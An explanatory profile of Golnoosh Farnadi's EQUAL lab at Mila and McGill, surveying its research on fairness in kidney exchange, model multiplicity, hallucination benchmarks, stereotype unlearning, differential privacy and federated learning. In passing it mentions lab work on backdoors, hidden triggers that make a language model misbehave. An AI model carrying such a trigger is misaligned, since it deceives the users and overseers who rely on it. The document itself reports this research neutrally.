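# Golnoosh Farnadi's EQUAL lab at Mila and McGill: research agenda and student work

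## The EQUAL lab: mission, members and place at Mila and McGill

The EQUAL lab is a research group in Montreal that studies whether machine learning systems discriminate, what they reveal about the people in their data, and how much people should rely on them. Golnoosh Farnadi, a computer scientist at McGill University, founded and leads the lab. It belongs to both McGill and Mila, the Quebec AI institute, where researchers from several Montreal universities work together. The name stands for "EQuity & EQuality Using AI and Learning algorithms".

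The EQUAL Lab says its mission is to promote equity and equality in AI systems, and it lists healthcare and finance among its fields of application. This description comes from the lab's own page, which also serves to recruit students, and is too broad to show what the group works on day to day. Farnadi is more specific in her note to applicants, where she says she wants students in "trustworthy machine learning, specifically fairness, privacy, robustness and explainability".

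Machine learning means letting a program find patterns in examples instead of writing its rules by hand. "Trustworthy" is the field's general term for the four properties Farnadi lists. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat people or groups justly, and how to make them do so. Researchers usually test for it by comparing demographic groups, meaning people who share a trait such as gender, ethnicity, religion or age. For example, they might check whether a hiring program rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Privacy concerns what a model reveals about the people whose data was used to build it, or who enter their data later. A robust model keeps working when its inputs change or when someone tries to break it. An explainable model lets people find out why it gave a particular answer.

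Since 2024 the lab has increasingly worked on language models, systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, such as those behind chatbots. Several of its studies center on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Most of the newest papers on Mila's staff directory page, *Golnoosh Farnadi*, are also about language models. That list includes papers led by groups elsewhere, so it overstates the lab's own output.

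### Farnadi's route to fairness

Farnadi received her doctorate in 2017 from KU Leuven and Ghent University, with a dissertation on user modelling in social media, which means inferring what people are like from what they do online. Her model used people's writing, page likes and uploaded images on Facebook to predict their personality traits. She knew it made mistakes. It might classify an outgoing person who seldom posted as shy, she told McCabe (2025) in *An ecosystem for AI collaboration*.

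Companies then began to contact her, wanting to use the software for hiring. The shy-person error does no harm in a research dataset, but a hiring tool that made it could reject quiet Facebook users for a reason unrelated to the work, and they would probably never find out. Farnadi told Davidson (2021), in *Reducing discrimination and bias in AI*, that the requests disappointed her. At the end of her doctorate, she wrote a chapter on the negative consequences of AI and changed her topic.

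Farnadi was then a postdoctoral researcher in Lise Getoor's group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2017–2018. In 2018 she began a postdoctoral fellowship from IVADO, a Quebec AI research consortium, at Université de Montréal and Mila. There she worked with Simon Lacoste-Julien and Michel Gendreau on fair sequential decisions under uncertainty, where a system makes a series of choices without knowing how each will turn out.

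The reasoning behind that work still explains a good deal of the lab's agenda. *Golnoosh Farnadi*, from CIFAR (the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research), describes it. Machine learning researchers had been working on fair predictions, while researchers in operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating scarce resources, had been working independently on fair decisions. But a fair prediction does not guarantee a fair decision. Suppose a model predicts who will repay a loan equally well for men and women. A bank with money for only a hundred loans still needs a rule for allocating them, and that rule can favour one group. Operations research has methods for designing such rules, but they are often deterministic (they treat their inputs as certain) and make too little use of data. Farnadi proposed to combine the strengths of both fields.

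She did so first at HEC Montréal, the business school of Université de Montréal. CIFAR gave her a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2021, and she told Davidson that this support let her hire people for the work. She seems to have moved to McGill in 2023, since Farnadi's course list, *Teaching*, has her last HEC course in winter 2023 and her first McGill course, Responsible AI, in winter 2024. She remains an adjunct professor at Université de Montréal and is a visiting faculty researcher at Google. Google also gave her research awards in 2021 and 2023, and Facebook gave her one in 2021 for work on privacy. These ties are relevant to the lab's audits of language models because both companies develop such models.

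### What she says about bias

When Davidson asked who is at risk if researchers neglect fairness, Farnadi answered "everyone", because nobody can tell in advance when, how or against whom an algorithm will discriminate. She gave two examples that are standard in the field. Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab found that commercial face recognition worked well on white men but poorly on Black women. An Amazon recruitment tool, trained on job applications from a ten-year period when most technical jobs went to men, rated women lower.

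Farnadi says bias can enter through the data, the model or the outcome. The data may cover one group far better than others, or may accurately record past discrimination. Designers build models for performance, so a model copies whatever patterns it finds and may amplify them. The outcome depends on the people who use the system. In *Making AI fairer*, a 2023 Mila profile, Farnadi warned that they may trust a model blindly and base decisions on its output, so correcting the model does not make the decision fair. With face recognition, there is also the prior question of whether anyone should use it at all and, if so, who.

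She also explained there why researchers cannot simply program fairness in. Anti-discrimination laws do not translate directly into formulas, and the field has many definitions of fairness. Researchers who work at the level of groups treat all women as alike and try to equalise their chances, or the system's errors, with those of men. This hides differences between, say, Black women and white women. Working at the level of individuals requires researchers to define what makes two people similar, and a definition that suits job applicants will not suit patients.

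Farnadi's remedies in 2021 were a human in the loop, more regulation, and outside auditors who would work with companies to find discrimination. She thought human oversight could have caught both the face recognition and the Amazon failures, and might have prevented them. But she had also warned about blind trust, and a person who simply defers to the software adds no oversight. Her answer was that the overseer must know which biases the system may have. This makes the auditor more important than the overseer, because somebody has to find the biases first. Auditing has since become a large part of the lab's work on the safety of language models.

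By 2023 Farnadi was also worried about ChatGPT and similar models. She said that they gave no sources, and that users couldn't tell whether a model was treating them worse than others because each user sees different answers. Most of the training data came from North America. She wanted to "break the trend of bigger and bigger models", which she thought leads to monopoly and to systems that work for one community. She preferred local data and less central control. The trend has continued, and the lab now spends much of its effort testing large models.

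Farnadi told McCabe that she does not see AI as black or white, and gave drug discovery as a case where it helps. She told Davidson that an equitable society might not come in her lifetime, but that she believed she could "actually solve some of these issues" in the next five years, a period that ended in November 2026.

### The members

The lab's page lists three postdocs, seven doctoral students and five master's students. The newest entries are from fall 2025, so the counts reflect the group at that time.

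| Member | Since | Position | Co-supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuan Shi | Spring 2025 | Postdoc, McGill | |
| Florian Carichon | Summer 2024 | Postdoc, McGill | |
| Afaf Taïk | Fall 2022 | Postdoc, Université de Montréal | |
| Cléa Chataigner | Fall 2025 | PhD, McGill | Pablo Piantanida |
| Aly M. Kassem | Fall 2025 | PhD, McGill | |
| Aditi Khandelwal | Fall 2024 | PhD, McGill | Siva Reddy |
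| Khaoula Chehbouni | Fall 2023 | PhD, McGill | Jackie Cheung |
| Mina Arzaghi | Fall 2023 | PhD, HEC Montréal | Jean-François Plante |
| Prakhar Ganesh | Winter 2023 | PhD, McGill | |
| William St-Arnaud | Fall 2021 | PhD, Université de Montréal | Margarida Carvalho |
| Hesam Asadollahzadeh | Fall 2025 | MSc, McGill | |
| Alireza Farashah | Fall 2024 | MSc, McGill | Negar Rostamzadeh |
| Marylou Fauchard | Fall 2024 | MSc, Université de Montréal | Margarida Carvalho |
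| Yash More | Fall 2023 | MSc, McGill | |
| Elahe Rahmati | Fall 2022 | MSc, Polytechnique Montréal | Thibaut Vidal |

Some of these people have probably left. Farnadi tells applicants to expect a master's degree to take at least two years and a doctorate at least four. On that schedule, More and Rahmati would have been due to finish before the end of 2025. Mila's directory is more recent but lists roles without names. It includes undergraduates and a collaborating researcher from the University of Windsor, while the roster has no undergraduates or collaborating researchers.

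Ganesh was still there in March 2026, when AIhub interviewed him as a third-year student for *Studying multiplicity* (2026). He studies multiplicity, the existence of several equally good models that give different answers for the same person or question. On his website, he describes his wider interest as the trouble that starts when machine learning moves "from the sandbox to the real world". He has written on multiplicity with Taïk and, with More, on extraction attacks, which are attempts to make a language model output parts of its training text.

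Chehbouni works on fairness and privacy in language models. She also works on these subjects at Statistics Canada, which she joined as a data scientist in 2022 and where she became a senior research scientist in May 2024. Going by the papers and code in Mila's directory, Khandelwal studies how a model trained mainly on English learns other languages, and Farashah studies how to remove an unwanted concept from an image generator. Kassem co-authored work on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

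According to the lab's records, four of its seven doctoral students had worked with Farnadi before starting their doctorates. Arzaghi, Chataigner and Kassem were interns, and Chehbouni was a master's student at HEC Montréal and then an intern. The lab does not publish where its former students went.

Some of the money comes from students' own scholarships. Chehbouni holds a doctoral scholarship of $25,000 a year for four years from FRQNT, a Quebec research funder. Chehbouni also holds one from Mila of $8,000 a year for three years, in a category for research on equity, diversity and inclusion.

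### The lab within Mila

Mila had 197 faculty members and 1,222 student researchers in October 2025, according to its *Impact Report 2024-2025* (2025), so EQUAL, a group of fifteen, is a small part of it. In December 2026, Mila's site listed responsible AI as one of six strategic priorities, alongside health; environment and energy; AI for science; language and image; and robotics. The lab works on most of the topics that Mila's *Responsible AI* covers: bias and discrimination, models that state falsehoods with confidence, the alignment and control of AI systems, and data privacy.

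Day to day, shared students connect the lab to neighbouring groups more than any programme does. Eight of the twelve students on the roster have a second supervisor, and Carvalho co-supervises two of them. Cheung's group at McGill University also lists Chehbouni as a doctoral student. Co-supervision gives a fairness student a second adviser with a different speciality. It also means that some of the lab's publications are equally the work of another group.

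The lab takes part in Mila's public programmes, but not consistently. According to New America's *Golnoosh Farnadi*, Farnadi has organised events on bias there since 2018, when Mila and IVADO held their first summer school on bias and discrimination. She also organised workshops on algorithmic discrimination at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, each year from 2020 to 2022. In 2023 Mila and UNESCO published a book on gaps in AI governance that Farnadi co-authored.

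Mila and Université de Montréal run a yearly summer school on responsible AI and human rights. Mila (2024) reports that Farnadi taught techniques for remedying algorithmic bias to 40 participants from 20 countries at the May 2024 edition. The 2026 school was held in Mexico City, and Mila's *Summer School in Responsible AI and Human Rights* does not mention anyone from the lab. In August 2024, Chehbouni spoke on bias and fairness at an AI Policy Compass event, part of a Mila training programme that still runs.

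Two newer programmes have no apparent link to the lab. The first is the AI Policy Fellowship, which paired policy researchers with Mila scientists for six months and ended in 2026. Mila's *AI Policy Fellowship Publications* does not list Farnadi as an adviser, though it lists three people who once co-supervised students or interns with her: Ulrich Aïvodji, Laurent Charlin and David Rolnick.

The other is the AI Safety Studio, which Mila (2025) launched in October 2025 under Simona Gandrabur to protect young people in distress who turn to chatbots. Its engineers build separate filters around a chatbot without changing the chatbot itself. University Affairs' *Mila aims to make chatbots safer* explains that a filter checks the user's message before the chatbot receives it and the reply before the user sees it, and can block, reword or redirect either. Mila (2026) released an early version for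 suicide prevention in July 2026 with ROOST, an organisation that makes open-source safety tools. The EQUAL lab studies a related subject, the safeguards inside language models, but Mila has announced no joint project.

### The lab within McGill

The lab's main link at McGill outside computer science is the McGill Collaborative for AI and Society (McCAIS), a network of researchers from different faculties. Farnadi led its launch in December 2023 as co-director and still held that post when McGill Reporter's *McGill students recognized for advancing responsible AI* (2025) quoted her on the network's student awards. McCAIS now lists Samira Rahimi, who works on AI in primary health care, and Elsa Vasseur, an animal scientist, as co-directors, with Farnadi in the wider leadership group. Farnadi's homepage still gives her former title.

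McCAIS pays for student projects and professors' research. Students who apply for its awards need supervisors from two different departments or faculties. Under Farnadi and Rahimi, McCAIS also began to prepare ethics modules for existing undergraduate courses, so that software engineering students, for example, would encounter ethical questions in their regular courses. Farnadi told McCabe that fields should mix because people who build AI for hospitals, schools or farms with nobody from those places on the team are "just creating a technical solution" and do not understand how anyone will use it.

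## Fairness and arbitrariness in automated decisions

Group fairness means equal rates across demographic groups. Researchers can choose which rate to equalise. The simplest version, demographic parity, requires the same share of favourable decisions in each group:

P(accepted | woman) = P(accepted | man)

Equalised odds compares only people with the same true outcome, so women who would repay a loan should get one as often as men who would, and likewise for those who would default. Accuracy parity requires the system to be right equally often for each group. The lab makes similar comparisons in its work on federated learning, where institutions train a shared model without pooling their data, and on chatbots' refusals.

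Individual fairness requires treating people alike when they are alike in relevant respects, and it can conflict with group fairness. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a bank that lends to anyone with a credit score of at least 600, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women qualify. Applicants with the same score get the same decision, but more men than women get loans. To give each group 50 loans, the bank would have to refuse ten men who qualified and accept ten women who did not. A man with a score of 605 might then lose out to a woman with 595. Whether this is unfair to him depends on whether their scores are comparable. If past discrimination has lowered women's scores, the two may be equally reliable borrowers, in which case the single threshold treated similar applicants differently.

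### Kidney exchange

Many people who need a kidney know someone willing to donate one, but the two are medically incompatible. A kidney exchange programme lets such pairs swap donors, and its software usually looks for the plan with the most transplants. *Individual Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs* (Farnadi, St-Arnaud and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that many plans can tie for the most transplants. The programme then carries out whichever one the software returns.

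Suppose pair A can swap kidneys with pair B or pair C. Either swap gives two transplants, one of them for A's patient. If the solver selects the swap between A and B, C's patient has no chance of a transplant, for no medical reason. A fair lottery between the two swaps would give B's and C's patients a one-half chance each without reducing the number of transplants.

The method lists all the optimal plans, then chooses a probability for each so that patients' chances are as equal as possible. One measure of inequality adds up how far each patient's chance is from the average. In the example the average is 2/3, and the lottery cuts the total distance from 4/3 to 2/3.

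William St-Arnaud, Farnadi and Behrouz Babaki contributed equally to the paper. St-Arnaud began his doctorate in the lab later that year. Economists had already equalised chances for two-way swaps in 2005. The paper covered three-way cycles and chains that start with a donor who has no patient of their own.

Ties were very common. Test pools of 70 built on Canadian data had 616,120 optimal plans on average. Many of these give kidneys to the same patients in a different arrangement, but 2,750 distinct sets of patients remained. Rerunning the solver does not give other patients a chance, since it returned the same plans when the researchers changed its random seed. Listing every plan is slow, and it exceeded a 30-minute limit for about half of the larger pools.

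The usual approach to fairness in these programmes is group fairness for hard-to-match patients, whose antibodies rule out most donors. On US test pools of 70, prioritising these patients raised the share of them who got a kidney from 46% to 58%, but lowered the average number of transplants from 24.33 to 23.67. The lottery kept the average at 24.33 because every plan in the draw is optimal. However, it raised the share only to 49%, so it does little for hard-to-match patients as a group.

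Patients who appear in no optimal plan still have no chance. When Farnadi and colleagues also admitted plans one transplant short of the maximum, 98–99% of patients in pools of 70 entered the draw. Losing at most one transplant seems a small sacrifice for including nearly everyone. But the model treats the pool as fixed, while in reality patients arrive, wait and get sicker. An equal chance may be the wrong rule for someone who cannot wait for the next round.

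### What fairness costs

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2022), in *Adaptation, Comparison and Practical Implementation of Fairness Schemes in Kidney Exchange Programs*, dropped the restriction to optimal plans and compared several ideas of fairness. The *European Journal of Operational Research* published the work in 2025. It measures what each rule gives up:

price of fairness = (most transplants possible − expected transplants under the rule) / most transplants possible

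Their example has six patients. One plan gives five transplants and leaves out one patient. Another includes that patient but leaves out two others, for four transplants. Choosing the smaller plan has a price of 1/5, or 0.2. If these were the only two plans, the rules would give these lotteries:

| Rule | Chance of the smaller plan | Expected transplants | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most transplants | 0 | 5 | 0 |
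| Individual fairness: least total distance from the average chance | 1/5 | 4.8 | 0.04 |
| Nash: largest sum of the logarithms of patients' chances | 1/3 | 4.67 | 0.07 |
| Rawls: highest chance for the worst-off patient | 1/2 | 4.5 | 0.10 |
| Priority to the hard-to-match, if the left-out patient is one | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |

The rules disagree about how much two patients should give up for a third, and mathematics cannot settle that.

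Individual fairness has a further problem once the draw includes plans that are not optimal. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, imagines a college admissions system that rejects every applicant. It treats similar people similarly, yet capable applicants can rightly complain. Similarly, a programme that transplants nobody gives every patient the same zero chance. Equality of chances therefore needs a second aim. St-Arnaud and colleagues combine it with the number of transplants, either as a weighted sum or by maximising the product of the gains on both aims over a chosen minimum. Using the product avoids having to decide how many units of fairness one transplant is worth, though someone must still choose the minimum. Their algorithm also adds plans to the lottery only as needed, so it can handle realistic pools without listing every possible plan.

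Other groups have adopted the approach. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) includes Farnadi's definition as a constraint in its model, and *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) also uses a lottery to choose among optimal plans.

### Multiplicity

Machine learning models can be equally accurate but disagree about individual people. This is called multiplicity, and an accuracy score does not reveal it. Suppose two models each decide yes or no on 100 applicants, and each is wrong about 10. Both are 90% accurate, whether they make the same mistakes and agree on everyone or make entirely different mistakes and disagree on 20 people. In the second case, those 20 people's outcomes depend on which model the company happened to choose.

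Prakhar Ganesh led a systematic review of multiplicity, *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), which found 80 papers that dealt with the subject in depth. Under its definition, models show multiplicity when they are close enough on every performance measure the developer cares about but differ by more than a set amount on something else, such as their individual predictions, explanations or fairness. About 35% of the papers concerned predictions, and fewer than half engaged with the consequences for responsible AI.

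The review traces multiplicity to developers' choices. Some are intentional, such as using a simpler model so that people can interpret it. Others are conventional, such as using a popular architecture without checking that it suits the task. Others are arbitrary, such as picking the random seed that sets a model's starting point. Most real choices mix the three.

Multiplicity allows a developer to search among equally accurate models for one that discriminates less. But a company can also search for a model that happens to pass a regulator's fairness test and is no fairer in use. An auditor who sees only the final model would have trouble telling which kind of search produced it.

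### When arbitrariness is a wrong

A rejected applicant might object that another equally good model would have accepted them. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that arbitrariness in hiring is not in itself a legal or moral problem. They worry about one system making the same arbitrary judgments across a whole sector. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject one qualified applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, all five reject one qualified applicant in 100,000. If they use the same model, all five reject one in ten. The total number of wrong rejections is the same, but with a shared model they all fall on the same people.

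This explains hiring well, but it doesn't cover courts or hospitals, where, as Ganesh and colleagues point out, a defendant or patient usually faces a single decision with no equivalent elsewhere. A judge who decides a case by flipping a coin wrongs the defendant even if it happens only once.

But the kidney lottery also settles a single high-stakes decision by chance, and it seems fairer than the solver's fixed choice. So arbitrariness can't be wrong in itself, even when the stakes are high. The difference is that patients B and C have equal claims to something only one of them can have, whereas the defendant is either guilty or not, and is owed an honest attempt to find out. Arbitrariness therefore seems wrong when it replaces a judgment that someone is owed, or when it repeatedly burdens the same people. The second case is common because models have less data on underrepresented groups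 and so tend to be more arbitrary about them.

The review recommends that developers who fear uniform outcomes and have no good reason for a particular choice choose arbitrarily instead of following convention. People may not accept that, since a 2024 study cited in the review found a strong aversion to any deliberate randomness in automated decisions. St-Arnaud and colleagues, however, defend lotteries using research on procedures, which suggests that people accept a bad result from a process they consider fair.

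### Prompt multiplicity

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) vary the prompt and keep the model fixed, because few people train several large language models to compare them, while anyone can word a question in several ways. A benchmark shows prompt multiplicity if a model's answer to at least one question changes with the form of the prompt. The benchmark's ambiguity is the share of questions where this happens.

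They tested 16 open models from families such as Llama, Pythia and OPT on eight multiple-choice benchmarks for factual errors, or "hallucinations". For most benchmarks they only shuffled the answer options or the worked examples in the prompt, which could not change the meaning. For one, they used automatic paraphrases without checking whether these kept the meaning.

The effects were largest on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. Llama2-13B-Chat got about 35% right with every prompt arrangement, but its answers changed between arrangements on 61% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct was equally accurate, but its answers changed on only 31%. Among the largest models of each family, Llama3-8B-Instruct was the only one whose answers changed on less than half of the questions.

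One multiple-choice question describes a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama3-8B's answer changed with the order of the options, while Llama3-8B-Instruct always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. A standard benchmark counts both as the same error, but asking again with the options reordered would expose only Llama3-8B's. Correcting Llama3-8B-Instruct's error requires an outside source or better training data.

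The study separates these errors by calculating how likely two randomly chosen prompts are to produce the same answer, and treats a likelihood of 80% or more as consistent. On TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions, most errors were consistent. On Med-HALT, far more of the answers were close to guesses, including many of the correct ones.

The figure of more than 50% depends on how ambiguity is defined and which models were tested. A question counts as ambiguous even if only one prompt in ten produces a different answer, so adding prompts can raise the figure but not lower it. The models are also old and small by the standards of late 2026, and a model that scores around 30% on medical questions is guessing on many of them. The rate for current models could be much lower, though the method is likely to remain useful after the figure is out of date.

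Ganesh and colleagues also tested four methods for detecting hallucinations, based on signs of the model's uncertainty. On three benchmarks, they compared each method's average scores for right and wrong answers, and for consistent and inconsistent ones. The scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 tests, and between right and wrong answers in 6 of 12. They conclude that detectors detect consistency, "not correctness". That is too strong, since half of the correctness tests found a significant difference, but they are right about the main danger, which is that a detector based on uncertainty will tend to miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

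Letting a model look things up reduced errors overall but added a new source of inconsistency, because the search tool found different documents for different wordings of the same question.

### Unlearning stereotypes

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or uses particular data or associations. Developers have mostly used it for privacy and safety, where the aim is to remove something. A gender stereotype is harder to unlearn, because the model should keep its information about men and women but stop favouring one answer.

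Mina Arzaghi led the lab's work on a method for this, Fairness-Aware Concept Unlearning (FACU). Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, use questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Before treatment, Llama-3.1 gave the stereotypical answers in the test set an average probability of 78%. FACU trains the model to minimise

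L = −λ₁·L_unlearn + λ₂·L_learn + λ₃·L_gap + λ₄·L_norm

The first term makes the stereotypical answer less likely, and the second makes the opposite answer more likely. The third, which is new, is the squared difference between the two probabilities, so it penalises the model for favouring either answer. The last keeps the model close to its original behaviour on neutral prompts. The λs set the weight of each term.

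Ordinary unlearning, which lacks the third term, cut Gemma-2's stereotypical answers from 81% to 0%, replacing one prejudice with its opposite. When the term was included, the gap between the two answers fell from 0.56 to 0.06 in Llama-3.1, from 0.61 to 0.09 in Gemma-2 and from 0.42 to 0.03 in Phi-3. The models' general command of language hardly changed. However, these gaps match the differences between average probabilities, so opposite leanings on different questions may partly cancel out.

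To test whether a model with fewer stereotypes makes fairer decisions, the researchers fine-tuned the models, with and without FACU, to predict employment, income above $50,000 and credit risk from three standard datasets. They measured the difference between men and women in three ways, and FACU improved 23 of the 27 resulting comparisons. The improvement was statistically significant for demographic parity and equalised odds but not for accuracy parity. The models' accuracy did not change significantly.

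Most of the gains were small. On the income data, FACU reduced the gap in favourable predictions from 0.308 to 0.303 for Llama and from 0.313 to 0.303 for Gemma. It removed about nine-tenths of the measured stereotype but only 2–3% of the gap in decisions, probably because fine-tuning teaches the model the inequalities in the income records. On the credit data, Phi's gap halved, but Llama's more than doubled, from 0.050 to 0.118, even though the unlearning questions were about money and loans. The credit dataset is small, and results on it vary a lot.

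FACU worked more reliably when combined with a second method, which adds a copy of each training example with the person's gender switched. The combination produced significant improvements on all three measures. Reducing stereotypes inside a model seems to help a little in most cases, but a bank would still have to test the model's decisions. The study covers only men and women, and only predictions from tables of data.

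### Unlearning across languages

A model that has unlearned something in English may still produce it in Hindi. Alireza Farashah led the lab's test of this with Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, in *Multilingual Amnesia* (Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers taught the model facts about 200 invented authors in ten languages, then made it unlearn the facts about two of them in one language at a time.

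Unlearning mostly affected only the language it was done in. In one example, a fictional author had won the Prix Goncourt. After unlearning in English, the model made up a different prize when asked in English but still gave the right one in French. After unlearning in French, it lost the fact in both languages, and its French answer broke down into repetition. If someone wanted their personal data removed, unlearning it only in English would leave it available to anyone who asked in another language.

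Some pairs of languages affected each other strongly. Unlearning in Russian cut the probability of the forgotten answers in English to 20% of its earlier level, while unlearning in English cut the probability in Russian to 38%. Similar sentence structure predicted transfer better than the other language differences tested, but with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40, it accounts for only about 12–16% of the variation. The study also disputes earlier work that explained transfer mainly by how much text exists in each language. An outside study, *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), found that shared script and language family matter, and that the amount of training text in a language drives the asymmetry. Language similarity and the amount of text probably both affect transfer.

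By contrast, unlearning stereotypes about nationalities in English sharply reduced stereotypical answers in all ten languages. However, the training rewarded the answer "Unknown", which was also one of the options in the test. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues found that without a safeguard the model gave neutral answers even to unrelated questions. The reduction may therefore partly reflect a tendency to choose "Unknown" that spread between languages, and the stereotypes may remain when a question doesn't offer that option.

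## Privacy in training data and in conversations with chatbots

Unlearning removes information after training. Differential privacy limits in advance how much one person's data can change a result, usually by adding random noise. Let D and D′ be datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be a randomised procedure, such as training a model. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs S,

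Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails. When δ is zero, adding someone's data can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and at most 148 times as likely at ε = 5.

Adding noise to protect privacy makes counts for small groups proportionally less accurate than counts for large ones. Suppose a hospital publishes how many patients in each ethnic group have a disease, and adds Laplace noise (random error centred on zero) of scale 10 to each count. One person changes a count by at most one, however large the group is, so every group needs the same noise. The average error is 10 patients, which is 1% of a group of 1,000 but 50% of a group of 20.

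Training a model adds a second problem. The standard private method, DP-SGD, calculates how each example would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed limit, and then adds noise. Examples from small groups often call for larger changes because the model fits them badly, so the limit removes more of what it could learn from them.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, parties called clients train one model together while each keeps its raw data. The clients may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. A central server sends a starting model to some of them. Each trains its copy on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes, called an update. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, and sends out the improved model. The process repeats for many rounds.

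An attacker can reconstruct some of the clients' data from the updates they send, even when the data itself stays with the clients. Clients who do not trust the server can add noise to their updates before sending them, but this takes more noise than adding it at the server, and clients with unusual data suffer most.

Saber Malekmohammadi, of Mila and the University of Waterloo, led the lab's attempt to fix this. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differential Privacy in Federated Learning through Robust Clustering* (Malekmohammadi, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) presents a method called RC-DPFL. It sorts clients into clusters with similar data and trains a separate model for each cluster, so clients in a small cluster no longer share a model that mostly fits everyone else.

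The noise makes it hard to sort the clients into clusters. The server can compare their updates only when they all started from the same model, which is true only in the first round. It can also assign each client to the cluster whose model has the lowest training loss, or smallest error, on that client's data. But early on all the models are poor, and a wrong assignment can distort the rest of the training. RC-DPFL therefore uses updates in the first round and training loss later.

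In the first round, each client also processes all its data as one batch. Every batch adds fresh noise, so fewer and larger batches give a cleaner update. Malekmohammadi and colleagues derive that the variance of the noise falls roughly with the cube of the batch size b:

noise variance ∝ 1/b³

A batch k times larger also makes the updates about k times smaller, because the client takes fewer steps, so the clusters move closer together. But the variance of the noise shrinks by a factor of k^3, so its typical size, the square root of the variance, shrinks by k^1.5. The clusters therefore end up √k times further apart relative to the noise, or ten times further apart if the batch is 100 times larger.

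The server then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the updates as points drawn from several overlapping bell-shaped distributions and gives each client a probability of belonging to each one. For the next few rounds, the server uses these probabilities to assign clients to clusters at random, so that a client whose cluster is uncertain does not get stuck in the wrong one. After that, it assigns clients based on training loss.

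The tests used three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CIFAR10 (small photographs). The researchers simulated 21 clients, with three in a minority cluster and six in each of three others. To make the clusters differ, they rotated each one's images by a different multiple of 90 degrees. In a second CIFAR10 test, they changed the labels instead. Budgets ran from ε = 2 to ε = 10. At ε = 5, accuracy for the minority clients was:

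| Data | One shared model | Clusters by loss only | RC-DPFL | True clusters known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotated | 64.0% | 79.1% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, rotated | 41.6% | 73.4% | 77.2% | 78.4% |
| CIFAR10, rotated | 30.0% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR10, relabelled | 12.9% | 32.1% | 32.2% | 32.9% |

On MNIST, RC-DPFL reduced the accuracy gap between majority and minority clients from 17 percentage points to just over one. But clustering by loss alone produced 15 of the 25 points that minority clients gained, so much of the benefit comes from having separate models. RC-DPFL was also more reliable, with minority accuracy varying by about 0.2 points over three runs, compared with 9 for clustering by loss.

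The advantage is smaller on harder images. On relabelled CIFAR10, clustering by loss alone worked better for the minority at budgets of 10, 3 and 2. RC-DPFL also requires knowing the number of clusters beforehand, and its privacy guarantee protects individual records rather than all of a client's data.

### Fairness for whom?

A year later, Taïk, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), who include two of the three RC-DPFL researchers, criticised this kind of test in *Fairness in Federated Learning*. They reviewed 121 papers and found five recurring pitfalls, some of which apply to the lab's own method.

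One mistake in federated learning research is to consider only servers and clients. A hospital may be the client, but its patients bear the consequences of a bad model. RC-DPFL has this problem because its minority is three simulated clients that don't represent any actual people.

Another is to test fairness on data unrelated to the uses that motivate the work. Fewer than 10% of the papers used data from the relevant field. Taïk and colleagues specifically criticise the use of rotated MNIST and CIFAR10 images, which were used to test RC-DPFL. Rotation changes every image in a cluster in the same way, whereas hospitals differ in patients, equipment and record-keeping all at once and may not form neat clusters. The tests are good evidence that the sorting can withstand noise, but weak evidence that it would help a minority of patients.

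RC-DPFL does better at avoiding the third pitfall, protecting the system instead of vulnerable people. In 26 of the papers, fairness meant rewarding clients according to their contribution, and some of these schemes give weaker models to the clients that contribute least. A clinic with few or unusual patients might then get a worse model. RC-DPFL is designed to improve the model for such a clinic.

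Researchers often intervene at one stage of training and ignore the rest. RC-DPFL changes both how clients train and how the server combines their updates. However, every client took part in every round of its tests, while real systems often drop phones with slow connections, which gives their owners' data less influence on the model.

Researchers also tend to use one definition of fairness where several apply. A fraud detector trained jointly by several banks could be equally accurate for every bank and still wrongly flag more customers from one ethnic group. RC-DPFL compares clients, here the banks, by accuracy and by how much accuracy they lose to privacy protection, so it would miss this failure of group fairness.

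### Detecting grooming

Khaoula Chehbouni has applied federated learning to detecting online grooming, in which predators win children's trust to exploit them sexually. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators* (Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that learns from private chats without collecting the messages.

Each phone uses an existing language model, BERT, to turn stretches of conversation into lists of 768 numbers, then trains a simple classifier on them. Most children never talk to a predator, so their phones hold no examples of grooming. The server therefore sends each phone 20 public examples, half of them grooming. Once trained, the detector examines 50 messages at a time, moving forward one message each time. It warns the user if it flags possible grooming in at least five of its last ten checks.

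The researchers simulated 10,000 phones for most of their tests. They scored each system on F-latency, which combines accuracy with how early the warnings come:

| Training | Grooming detected | False alarms | F-latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, no noise | 95% | 7% | 0.63 |
| Federated, no noise | 85% | 3% | 0.64 |
| Federated, noise in the phone's training data | 64% | 2% | 0.52 |
| Federated, noise during the phone's training (DP-SGD) | 86% | 4% | 0.61 |
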